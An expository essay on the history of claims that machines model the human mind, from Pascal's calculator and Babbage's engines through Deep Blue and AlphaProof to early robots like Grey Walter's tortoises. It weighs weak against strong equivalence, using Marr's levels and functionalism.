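# Machines as models of the human mind: the history of the claim and the evidence for it

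## What it means for a machine to model human thinking

People have compared the mind to machines for about as long as machines have been able to calculate. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes conceived of the mind as a "calculating machine", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Later writers compared it to the telephone switchboard, then the digital computer, and in recent years the language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The Mechanical Mind in History* (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, 2008) calls the wider enterprise the "mechanization of mind", the attempt to understand the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour in both natural and artificial systems. Within this enterprise, a cognitive model is a system meant to explain how people carry out a mental task, not just to perform it.

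The claim that a machine models human thinking can mean that it does a task people do, that it responds as people do, or that it uses the same process people use. Writers often treat these as one claim, but they differ even for a task as simple as addition.

### Three claims about adding

Suppose a pocket calculator and a seven-year-old are both given 47 + 28, and the calculator shows 75. We can establish that the calculator does the task without looking at the child.

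A child who adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5 and forgets to carry the 1 will answer 65, which a working calculator never will. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), applies the term to a theory that accounts only for a person's input-output behaviour. An engineer could make the calculator match the child by storing the child's answers from an exercise book, right and wrong, and having the machine look them up. For the sums in that book, machine and child would be weakly equivalent, even though the child did not look anything up.

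Strong equivalence is the claim that a machine produces the same outputs as people by the same process, built from the same basic operations. In the cognitive science textbook *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson (2013) requires the same algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) and the same architecture (the basic operations and memory on which the procedure runs). Pylyshyn gives computer arithmetic as an example that fails this test. Computers add with binary numbers and special-purpose operations because that is faster, but this method is completely different from the one taught in school.

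Judging strong equivalence also requires knowing how the person does the task, which is hard to find out even for small sums. *Materials count*, a study of young children's addition, lists four strategies. To add 4 + 3, a child may count out both numbers and then the total, count on from four ("five, six, seven"), break the sum into easier ones, or recall the answer. Children generally start by counting everything and later rely more on recall and on breaking sums up, so a machine meant to add like a child has to match children of a particular age.

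How adults add small numbers is no easier to establish. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, recount Groen and Parkman's finding that first graders take about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as they would if they counted on from the larger one. For adults the figure is about 20 milliseconds. That seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults recall the answer. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues had thirty adults point to answers on a number line. The finger headed first for the larger number, then turned towards the answer, and it turned later when the smaller number was bigger. They interpreted this as stepwise movement along a mental number line. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated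 counting*, argue instead that adults count, with so much practice that it has become automatic, though some colleagues still favour recall. If psychologists still dispute how an adult adds 3 and 4, a claim of strong equivalence for chess or conversation needs strong evidence.

### Describing machines as people, and people as machines

Anthropomorphism means describing or explaining something nonhuman in terms made for human minds. Pylyshyn does this mildly when he asks how a calculator "knows" the logarithm of a number. The word is harmless there because he is asking for a description of the calculator's method, but readers would be wrong to take it as evidence that the method is a human one.

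People are also described in terms made for machines. Block reports in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that cognitive scientists often describe the mind as the brain's software. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, calls the view that the brain is a digital computer "cognitivism". But the idea of the computer also drew on people. Alan Turing's "computing machine" of 1936, the mathematical ancestor of the modern computer, does things analogous to what a human mathematician does in working out a function by rote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. The machine's definition thus included a description of a person calculating before the machine was used as a theory of human thinking. Some resemblance was therefore there from the start, though only for calculation by fixed rules.

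### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr worked out a vocabulary for stating where two systems agree. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he distinguishes three levels at which one must understand any information-processing device, and explains them using a supermarket cash register.

- **Computational theory:** what the device computes, and why. The register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. (Marr holds that these rules define addition. Strictly, they also fit adding hours round a clock face.)
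- **Representation and algorithm:** how the device does it. Thirty-seven can appear as 37, as XXXVII or as the binary 100101, and the choice makes some procedures easy and others painful. With ordinary numerals one can add the rightmost digits first and carry.
- **Hardware implementation:** which physical parts do the work. Marr mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

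A machine that does the same task as people matches them at the top of Marr's three levels, which describes what is computed. Strong equivalence also requires a match at the middle level, the algorithm, but the hardware may differ completely. Marr suggests, for example, that a child who adds from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm as a cash register.

Marr's claim seems to contradict Pylyshyn's verdict, but the two men have different machines in mind. Marr notes that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert to binary. The two men also compare the processes at different levels of detail. A child and a cash register may both add by columns and carry, but the register's circuits do not add 7 and 8 by counting on fingers, as a child might.

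A claim that a machine models human thinking therefore includes a claim about which operations are basic. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, argues that an operation is basic only if it contains no further steps that themselves involve representations. Evidence of such steps shows that an operation is not basic, but no evidence can show that the analysis has gone far enough. He adds that a basic operation must not change with what a person believes or wants. In a well-known experiment on mental images, people who had memorised a map took longer to shift their attention between two places on it in imagination when the places were farther apart, and many researchers concluded that the mind stores images in something like a space. When Pylyshyn and his colleagues instead asked people to imagine a light going off at one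 place and on at another, distance no longer affected the time they took. He attributed the original delay to what people took "scanning" to involve. If so, a program with spatial images built in would have reproduced the delay for the wrong reason.

Some philosophers of neuroscience object to any strict separation of levels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they see levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism and think a good explanation has to connect them. Their objection is about how to explain a brain, so it does not contradict Marr's observation that one procedure can run on very different parts.

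### Functionalism

Strong equivalence between a person and a machine is possible only if a mental process can occur outside a brain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the standard reason for thinking it can. In *The nature of mental states* (1975), he proposes that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He describes a table that lists, for every combination of inner state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table defines the states purely by these relations, so anything whose states follow it has the same functional organisation, whatever its material.

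Putnam's main argument compares mammals with octopuses. If every mental state were a physical-chemical state of the brain, a hungry mammal and a hungry octopus would have to be in the same one. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state found in both animals differs physically between them, and a single case would refute the theory. The two animals could still share a pattern of causes and effects, and by the same reasoning so could a machine.

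Functionalism requires more than matching behaviour, since the table also includes the inner states and the transitions between them. Putnam calls similar behaviour "at least a reason to suspect" similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Some AI researchers went further. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes a radical version of functionalism on which weak equivalence, a match in behaviour alone, is enough to explain the mind. The paper contrasts functional models, which aim to reproduce what a natural system does, with structural models, whose inner organisation must also correspond to that of the system. An aeroplane, for example, reproduces a bird's ability to fly, but its mechanism does not explain how birds fly.

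Da Pelo and colleagues treat the contrast as a scale. At the structural end, a model becomes a copy. They cite Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A useful model leaves things out, and its author has to say which correspondences matter. Da Pelo and colleagues call it the "ascription fallacy" to infer from a system's human-level output that it works as people do.

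### How neural networks and language models learn

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely patterned on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. An engineer can look up how a calculator adds, but finding out how a neural network does a task is much harder.

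A single unit with two inputs can learn to add. If both weights start at 0.5, the unit responds to 3 and 4 with 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, which is 3.5 short of the correct answer, 7. The training program multiplies that shortfall by each input and by a small step size, say 0.01, and adds the result to that input's weight. The weights become 0.605 and 0.64, and the unit now produces about 4.4 for the same inputs. After training on many different sums, both weights settle close to 1. The unit then adds pairs of numbers it was not trained on, without using columns, carrying or counting.

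Larger networks stack units in layers and put each unit's total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Without that function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. The designers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but the procedure the finished network carries out results from training, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

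A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer combines information from earlier tokens, weighted by its relevance to the current one. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

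Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on smaller and more selective material. They use example answers written by people, ratings of the model's own answers, and automatic checks for tasks whose results can be verified. Other researchers have fine-tuned a language model on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, as they did to build Centaur. Many models now also produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer, such as "7 plus 8 is 15, write 5, carry 1".

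People wrote most of the text used in a language model's original training, so learning to predict it pushes the model's output towards what people would write, including common mistakes. The measure of error compares the model's predicted tokens with those in the text and does not account for how a person arrived at them. A chain of thought does not settle whether the model thinks as people do, because the model produces that text by the same token-by-token prediction.

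### The evidence on offer

Researchers can still learn something about procedure from behaviour if they look beyond the answers. Dawson sorts the useful observations into intermediate steps, relative difficulty and errors, all of which can be seen in arithmetic. A child who mutters "carry the one" while adding reveals an intermediate step. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a 2025 review of eye-tracking research, reports that people take longer over sums that need a carry. Pylyshyn describes a model called BUGGY, built entirely on the mistakes children make in arithmetic, mostly subtraction. These mistakes had seemed random and careless, but they could be explained by assuming a large number of very detailed rules and sub-procedures.

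Inferring the number of steps from reaction times assumes that more steps take more time, and Pylyshyn accepts that researchers must justify that assumption independently. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that timing can count for or against a computational theory only if each type of mental state corresponds to a type of physical state. This would be awkward for functionalists, whose theory was meant to leave open how mental states are physically realized.

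People have offered seven kinds of evidence that a machine models the mind. The first is success at a task thought to need a mind, such as proving theorems, and the second is a robot that moves or learns like an animal. The third, used by psychologists, is a match between a program's steps and a think-aloud protocol, the transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. The fourth is a machine's performance in conversation and on psychological tests, and the fifth is human-like errors in a network's output. More recently, researchers have used models to predict people's choices and brain recordings, which is the sixth kind, and have examined the models' inner workings, which is the seventh. For each kind, one can ask whether it shows that the machine does the task, that it responds as people do, or that it works as they do.

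## Doing tasks thought to need a mind: calculators, chess programs and theorem provers

In 1642 the eighteen-year-old Blaise Pascal began designing a calculating machine to help his father, a tax supervisor in Rouen. The user turns a wheel for each digit with a stylus, and a row of windows shows the running total. Because the wheels turn in only one direction, the machine can add but cannot subtract by running backwards. Pascal instead used nines' complements, which are formed by subtracting each digit of a number from 9, so 652 becomes 347.

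To subtract 187 from 652, the user enters 347, which is the complement of 652 (999 − 652), and adds 187 to get 534. The complement of 534 is 465, the answer. The user can read this last complement without calculating it, by sliding a bar to uncover a second row of figures on the digit drums that shows the complements. The method works because 999 − (347 + 187) equals (999 − 347) − 187, and 999 − 347 is 652.

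A schoolchild gets 465 by borrowing. She borrows ten from the next column to take 7 from 2, then borrows again to take away the 8. Pascal's machine never borrows, but it carries twice in this sum. A wheel turning towards 9 lifts a weighted arm, which drops as the wheel passes from 9 to 0 and pushes the next wheel on by one. The Computer History Museum's *Pascal Adder (Pascaline)* calls this mechanism complicated and unreliable. If the first carry failed, the total would be 524 and the answer 475. A child who borrows for the units but forgets to take the ten off the tens column also gets 475, so child and machine can give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

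### What early writers claimed

Pascal wrote in *Pensées* that his arithmetical machine produces results closer to thought than anything animals do, but does nothing that would lead us to attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. Elsewhere in the book he calls people "as much automata as minds", but by the automaton he means habit, which makes us believe without proof that the sun will rise tomorrow. In these passages, at least, he compares the calculator's results, not its methods, with thought, and does not offer it as a model of human reasoning.

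Thomas Hobbes came closer to that idea. In *Leviathan* (1651) he held that reason is "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting the consequences of names. In his account, two names added together make a statement, and two statements make an argument. If Hobbes was right, a machine that reckons does part of what a reasoner does. But he did not explain how a machine could add names.

Gottfried Leibniz designed a calculator that could also multiply and divide, and thought it beneath excellent men to spend their time on sums that any peasant could do with a machine. But he denied that machinery could explain perception. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. However, a visitor to an enlarged Pascal calculator would see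 only wheels and falling weights, yet the machine subtracts, so failing to find a process among the parts does not prove that it is absent. Leibniz could reply that once someone has explained the method of complements, the visitor understands why those motions amount to subtraction, and that nobody has explained perception in this way.

In the eighteenth century, calculators seldom led people to imagine intelligent machines. Automata, the clockwork figures of people and animals, did so more often, as Daston notes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017), following the historian Matthew Jones. In *L'Homme machine* (1748), the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie treated the whole person, mind included, as a machine. He described the body as "a machine that winds its own springs" (quoted in UC San Diego's *Metaphors and Historical Conceptions of the Brain*).

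The most famous automaton of the time was Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, which he showed in 1739. *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* (Riskin, 2003) describes how it swallowed grain and, after a pause, produced what looked like real droppings. The grain went no further than a tube below the mouth, and the droppings had been loaded beforehand, though Vaucanson said that the duck dissolved its food as a living bird does. Spectators saw grain go in and droppings come out, and wrongly inferred that the duck had digested the grain. The duck differs in this from Pascal's calculator, which does subtract, though not as a child does.

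### How calculation lost its standing

According to Gigerenzer's *Computers* (2015), Enlightenment thinkers saw skill in calculation as the essence of intelligence. People told stories of Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss doing remarkable sums in their heads as children, and took these feats as early signs of mathematical genius. Calculation began to lose this standing before machines could do it reliably.

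In 1791 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for a vast new set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables to suit the metric system. He could not expect to live long enough to finish them by the existing methods. Then he happened upon the passage in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* on the division of labour in pin-making, and decided to "manufacture" his logarithms in the same way. *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* describes three groups of workers. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people experienced in calculation used the formulas to produce starting numbers, and seventy or eighty others, who needed to know only how to add and subtract, filled in the rest.

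The plan relied on the method of differences, which is easiest to see with square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. The next gap must therefore be 9 and the next square 25, so someone who has never heard of squares can continue the list by addition alone. Over a short stretch, logarithms come close enough to such a pattern for the method to work. The skilled calculators supplied the top line of each sheet, and the workers filled in the other ninety-nine by adding and subtracting. De Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of the roughly 2.3 million numbers came directly from formulas.

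De Prony also remarked that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers "who had the most limited intelligence". This is weak evidence because he gives no counts and does not explain how he judged anyone's intelligence. He also described the group as very mixed, including people who had taken the work to escape the political dangers of the Revolution. But the English mathematician Charles Babbage often repeated the remark, and it supported his conclusion that if workers could add reliably without understanding the tables, a machine could replace them.

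Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the work of de Prony's lowest group. *Automatic Computation* describes his engines as a "manufactory of numbers". His later and more general Analytical Engine, which he never completed, had a "mill" and a "store", terms that Gigerenzer traces to the textile industry. Babbage also used words normally applied to minds. When a machine adds 1 to 9,999, each wheel must normally wait for a carry from the wheel before it. Babbage designed linkages that detected which wheels stood at 9 and would therefore pass on a carry, so that all the affected wheels could move at once. In his memoirs he called this teaching the engine "to foresee". The word describes the effect well, but the mechanism only responds to the wheels' current positions.

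Ada Lovelace, who published an account of the Analytical Engine in 1843, wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was denying that the ideas came from the engine, but she did not think it was limited to arithmetic. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form.

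One admirer praised the Difference Engine for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process". Daston finds that when calculating machines became common, from about 1870, they made the people who calculated seem mechanical and did little to make machines seem intelligent. Psychologists and mathematicians now insisted that great mathematicians were rarely brilliant calculators, and that the reverse was rarer still. In the 1890s, when calculating prodigies had become music-hall acts, the French psychologist Alfred Binet set a professional prodigy against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that prodigies were exceptional for their memory and attention.

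People who calculated for a living still had to think about the work, even when they used machines. In 1837 the staff who calculated Britain's *Nautical Almanac* protested against working an extra hour, saying their regular day was long enough for such an "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Nearly a century later, operators of calculating machines on the French railways had to follow sixteen steps for each calculation and check the machine constantly. The psychologists who tested them thought nobody could do this for long without rest.

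Machines also shifted some of the thinking to other people. At the *Nautical Almanac*, the superintendent had once told one man to work out the Moon's transits and received the finished tables four or five months later. By the early 1930s he was dividing the job among six or seven people and writing 100 to 120 sets of instructions for them. The machines often used methods that nobody had learned at school. The Seguin machine, for instance, multiplied by treating numbers as polynomials in powers of ten instead of by repeated addition. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, argues that all AI involves a relationship in which artefacts appear to do people's cognitive work, and that hiding the human part distorts the science of the mind. The *Almanac* supports that warning, because someone who watched only the adding machines would have missed most of the planning.

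### Logic machines and Peirce's question

In 1869, the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons built a machine that did logic. It had a keyboard like a small piano's and handled up to four terms, A, B, C and D, each standing for a property. A capital letter meant that an object had the property, and a small letter meant that it didn't. Four properties give sixteen possible kinds of object, from ABCD to abcd. When the user entered a premise, the machine removed every kind that the premise ruled out.

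Suppose the premises are "All D is C" and "All C is B". The first premise removes every combination with D but not C, and the second removes every combination with C but not B. Eight combinations remain: ABCD, ABCd, ABcd, Abcd and the same four with a in place of A. Every remaining combination that contains D also contains B, so all D is B. The machine did not print that conclusion, so the user had to find it in the list. The American philosopher Peirce, in *Logical Machines* (1887), thought this was much harder than working out the answer unaided. He preferred Allan Marquand's machine, which needed two key presses for a simple syllogism, while Jevons's needed ten movements.

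The philosopher F. H. Bradley concluded that Jevons's machine did not really draw inferences. *Logical machines* (Amini, 2018) quotes him as saying that "reading" the conclusion is "to some extent making it". This objection is fair for a machine that leaves its user with eight combinations to compare, but weaker for one that displays the conclusion itself. Peirce recalled seeing Marquand's machine do this. Someone set up three premises about a board of bondholders and shareholders and turned the crank, and the machine showed that no shareholder was a bondholder.

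Peirce asked how much of the business of thinking a machine could do, and how much it must leave to "the living mind". To make a machine reason from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C", he explained, its builder connects the parts so that event A forces event B, and B forces C. A then forces C without any further work. Peirce thought people do "substantially the same thing" when they construct an image in imagination and observe what follows. But he also thought that, in this sense, every machine reasons. In a later manuscript, available on FromThePage, he calls a fast yacht a reasoning machine that solves problems in hydrodynamics. Calling Jevons's machine a reasoner in this sense therefore does little to connect it with human minds.

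Peirce thought all machines had two limitations. They had no initiative, so they could not find their own problems or choose between procedures, and each could do only what it was built to do. His test case was a theorem of projective geometry with simple premises and a proof of 70 or 80 steps. He asked how a machine could "automatically thread its way through such a labyrinth". Even if one could, he thought, it would lack originality. He did not consider this a fault, because people want a machine to do their business rather than its own.

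Computer programs began proving theorems in the 1950s. The Logic Theorist, whose designers took hints from human problem-solving, proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in about three minutes of computing. Wang used a systematic procedure from mathematical logic and did not try to imitate a person. The two programs did the same kind of task by different methods, so success at it cannot show which method people use. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s.

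### Chess and the AI effect

People considered chess a much better test of intellect than arithmetic. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. The program looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored each resulting position on such things as material and the safety of the king, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or some 36 billion in three minutes. The usual estimate, from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies, is that a grandmaster considers perhaps a hundred before choosing a move. Grandmasters rely on experience to know which positions to consider.

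In February 1996, Kasparov lost a game to an earlier version of Deep Blue, although he won the match. He wrote in *Time* magazine that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he had once believed chess required thought, but now realised that it did not. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

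Writers on AI call this reaction the AI effect. Once machines can do a task, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The same thing had happened to calculation before the effect had a name, although De Prony's workers had already lowered its standing before reliable machines arrived. Chess masters, by contrast, kept their reputation as thinkers after Deep Blue.

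### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Their score of 28 out of 42 would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved.

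AlphaProof combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps, and the program Lean checks that each step is valid. Anyone can inspect every logical step, so there is no doubt that the system did the task, whereas spectators of Vaucanson's duck could see only what went in and what came out. AlphaProof also had to choose between possible routes to a proof, which Peirce thought no machine could do.

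People translated the problems by hand into Lean's formal language and allowed AlphaProof up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. But nobody supplied the proofs, so AlphaProof did more than carry out steps that people already knew how to order it to perform. That counts against Lovelace's claim, taken literally, although people had chosen the problems and designed the search.

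### Does the machine think, or did the task never need thought?

People who conclude from such successes that a machine thinks as we do are assuming that there is only one way to do the task. Pascal's calculator shows that this is false for subtraction, and Deep Blue shows that it is false for chess. If we define thinking as whatever solves problems of a certain kind, then Deep Blue thinks, but we learn nothing from this about how Kasparov chooses his moves.

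The opposite conclusion, that the task never needed thought, makes a similar mistake. If a machine without some mental ability does a task, the task can be done without that ability, but people may still use it. A clerk adding columns for the *Nautical Almanac* had to concentrate, even though a machine could add them without concentrating. Hofstadter's comparison with flight avoids this mistake, since birds still have to flap their wings even though aircraft don't. The claim also becomes untestable if someone drops every task from the list as soon as a machine succeeds at it, because then no success can count as evidence.

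Still, it can be reasonable to treat a task as weaker evidence of intelligence than before. We take a skill as a sign of intelligence in people partly because other abilities usually accompany it. A strong human chess player can also hold a conversation and plan a journey. Deep Blue could do neither, so its chess was not evidence of any wider ability. Binet's contemporaries argued that calculation was a poor guide to mathematical talent even in people. A critic who revises a test for such reasons should be able to say which further ability the machine lacks and what performance would demonstrate that ability.

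A machine's success at a task shows that a mechanical procedure for the task exists. This refutes the claim that no machine could do it, or that it requires something the machine plainly lacks. In Marr's terms, success shows that the machine and the mind match in what they compute, but leaves open whether they use the same algorithm. Some successes also rule out the simplest mechanisms. A table of stored answers could get every sum in an exercise book right, but it could not have contained a proof of the Robbins conjecture before anyone had found one. EQP must therefore have combined known results into new ones. Mathematicians do that too, but so does any program that searches for proofs, whatever its method.

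## Machines that move and learn like animals

Deep Blue and EQP did things that only people had done before. From the 1910s, engineers and psychologists also built machines to do what much simpler animals do, such as turning towards a light or learning a maze. These machines looked less like animals than Vaucanson's duck did, but their makers often made stronger claims about them. Many of the makers started from a theory of how an animal produces its behaviour and hoped that a working machine built on the same principle would support the theory.

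### The electric dog

According to the biologist Jacques Loeb's theory of tropisms, a moth flies to a flame because light that falls more strongly on one eye makes the muscles on the two sides of its body pull unequally. The moth turns until both eyes receive the same light, and then heads straight for the source. Loeb denied that it does this because it likes light or is curious about it.

In 1912 the American inventor John Hammond Jr. sketched a vehicle that would steer itself towards light. The writings of the biologist Jacques Loeb influenced the sketch, according to *Seleno, the Electric Dog*, and Hammond left Benjamin Miessner and a mechanic, Joseph Broich, to build the machine. It was a box about three feet long, on three wheels, with two large lenses at the front. It detected light with two cells of selenium, which conducts electricity better in the light. Light on either cell switched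 on the driving motor. Light on only one also turned the rear wheel, which swung the machine round until the other cell was lit too. The machine then ran straight. It followed a hand torch around a room at about three feet a second, and people called it the "electric dog". Its makers also had in mind a torpedo that would steer towards an enemy's searchlight.

Loeb concluded that there was no more reason to attribute sensations of brightness or pleasure to lower animals than to the machine. The machine shows that a simple mechanism is enough to steer something towards light. Loeb also took it as support for his account of animals, because his theory had guided the design. That inference is weaker, since a machine with a different mechanism might have followed the torch just as well.

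He had better evidence from animals. A fly with one eye blackened tends to walk in circles with the good eye towards the centre, as the theory predicts and as the electric dog would have done with one lens covered. Blowfly larvae crawl away from light, and Bradley Patten measured thousands of their trails as they passed between two lamps. When the lamps were equally bright, the larvae went almost straight. When the lamps differed by 25 per cent, the larvae veered about 9 degrees towards the dimmer one, and at 50 per cent about 20 degrees. Brightening both lamps together made no difference. The electric dog's relays were either on or off, so its design would not have produced these graded angles.

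### Machines that learn

The electric dog always reacted to light in the same way, whatever had happened to it before. The psychologist William McDougall argued that no machine could change its behaviour through memory. The American psychologist Clark Hull set out to build one that did, working with the chemist H. D. Baernstein, and they announced it in *Science* in 1929. Their machine imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog that has repeatedly heard a bell before being fed begins to salivate at the bell alone.

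*The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) describes the circuit, in which one push button stood for the food, another for the bell, and a lamp for the saliva. At first only the food button lit the lamp. The memory was two U-shaped tubes of mercury and toluene, a liquid that expands when heated and pushes the mercury up.

1. The operator held down the bell button for a couple of seconds. This warmed the first tube, and its mercury rose and closed a switch.
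2. The operator pressed the food button. The lamp lit, and current also flowed through the closed switch to a heater around the second tube.
3. The mercury in the second tube rose until it touched a wire from the bell button. For a time after that, the bell button lit the lamp by itself.

Without the first step the switch stayed open, so the food button alone had no lasting effect.

Hull and Baernstein concluded that learning and thought, like flying, do not require living tissue. Their machine supports this for one simple kind of learning, but it was a doubtful model of how dogs learn. If the operator trained it with two buttons together, representing, say, a bell and a light, either one would later light the lamp. Hull knew this effect in animals as redintegration. But Cordeschi points out that the second button would have lit the lamp even if the operator had left it out of the training.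 The same behaviour could therefore illustrate a different principle of Pavlov's, that a response spreads to stimuli never paired with food. Hull and the engineer Robert Krueger later designed a circuit with rechargeable cells that imitated redintegration better.

In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson built a machine that learned by trial and error. Three electromagnets surrounded a hanging iron pendulum, which swung to whichever pulled hardest. Ellson made the weakest magnet the goal. An automatic device strengthened the goal magnet when the pendulum reached it and weakened each of the others when the pendulum reached them. In four successive rounds, the pendulum needed six tries to reach the goal, then four, two and one. Hull had earlier calculated the same sequence for an imaginary animal. Cordeschi suggests that this may have been the first detailed match between a machine's intelligent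 performance and an organism's. But because the organism was imaginary, the match shows only that Ellson's machine correctly implemented Hull's theory, not that the theory was true of real rats, which only experiments on rats could test.

The engineer Thomas Ross and the psychologist Stevenson Smith completed a maze-running machine in the same year. It ran on three wheels through twelve Y-shaped forks, each with one dead end. On its first run it entered every dead end and backed out, and tabs on a rotating disc recorded which turns had succeeded. On the second run the tabs steered it past all twelve dead ends. Cordeschi notes that such perfect learning was unlike an animal's.

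Ross drew a more careful conclusion than Loeb had. He wrote in 1938 that a working machine shows "that a machine is capable of that kind of performance", but not that only this sort of machine could produce it. He thought people kept making the mistake of assuming that anyone who builds a learning machine must believe animals are physically built the same way. He still thought building one was worthwhile, because people can be fairly sure they understand a mechanism if they can make one.

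The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a brain could adapt to conditions that nobody had prepared it for. His homeostat of 1948 had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position set the current it sent to the others, so a push on one magnet disturbed all four. If the magnets drifted back to the centre, the connections stayed as they were. If a magnet swung past a set limit, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 connection settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, and kept switching until the whole system settled. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the homeostat would switch settings until it was stable again.

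He inferred that a brain could adapt in this way, changing its connections until variables such as body temperature returned to safe limits. *A Machine Capable of Being Conditioned* describes the homeostat as simulating the human organism in its search for equilibrium, but its four magnets had no specifically human features. The homeostat also kept no record of settings that had worked, so it had to search again if an earlier situation returned, whereas an animal can often remember what it did last time.

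### Grey Walter's tortoises

In December 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed reporters two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He wanted to test the idea that a brain's abilities depend less on how many parts it has than on how richly they are connected. Even two cells, A and B, can behave in seven ways, as Holland recounts in *The first biologically inspired robots*: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. Walter noted that an observer could identify the first four by watching, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the last three.

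Each tortoise accordingly had two valves (the amplifiers used in radios), two senses and two motors. One motor drove the front wheel. The other steered it, and also turned a photocell that always pointed in the same direction as the wheel. The circuit connected these parts so that the tortoise had four patterns of behaviour:

- **In the dark**, both motors ran, and the tortoise looped across the floor while the photocell swept the room.
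- **In moderate light**, the steering stopped and the driving motor speeded up. If the tortoise drifted off course, the photocell lost the light and the steering started again, which brought the tortoise closer to the right heading.
- **In very bright light**, the steering restarted at half speed while the tortoise kept driving, so it veered away.
- **When something pushed the shell**, the amplifiers began to oscillate, switching the motors about once a second. The tortoise butted and turned until it was clear, and light had no effect on it in the meantime.

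Loeb's theory required two eyes that receive different amounts of light at the same moment. The tortoise found a light with a single eye, which it pointed in different directions at different times. The two machines both go to a light but by different methods, which confirms Ross's warning.

Walter said that the tortoises had free will, "in the sense of unpredictability". A tortoise placed midway between two equal lights did not get stuck, because the sweeping photocell always met one light before the other. He made a stronger claim, about self-recognition, based on how a tortoise behaved in front of a mirror. Its headlamp shone only while the steering motor ran. When the photocell picked up the headlamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out, which started the steering again, so the tortoise flickered and jigged. Walter wrote that if an animal did this, a biologist "would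 be justified in attributing to it a capacity for self-recognition". But the circuit could not tell its own light from any other, so the jig is better evidence that the biologist's test was too easy than that the tortoise recognized itself.

The surviving photograph does not show the jig clearly. Elsie carried a candle so that the camera could record her path, and the candle was far brighter than the headlamp and stayed lit. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the mirror.

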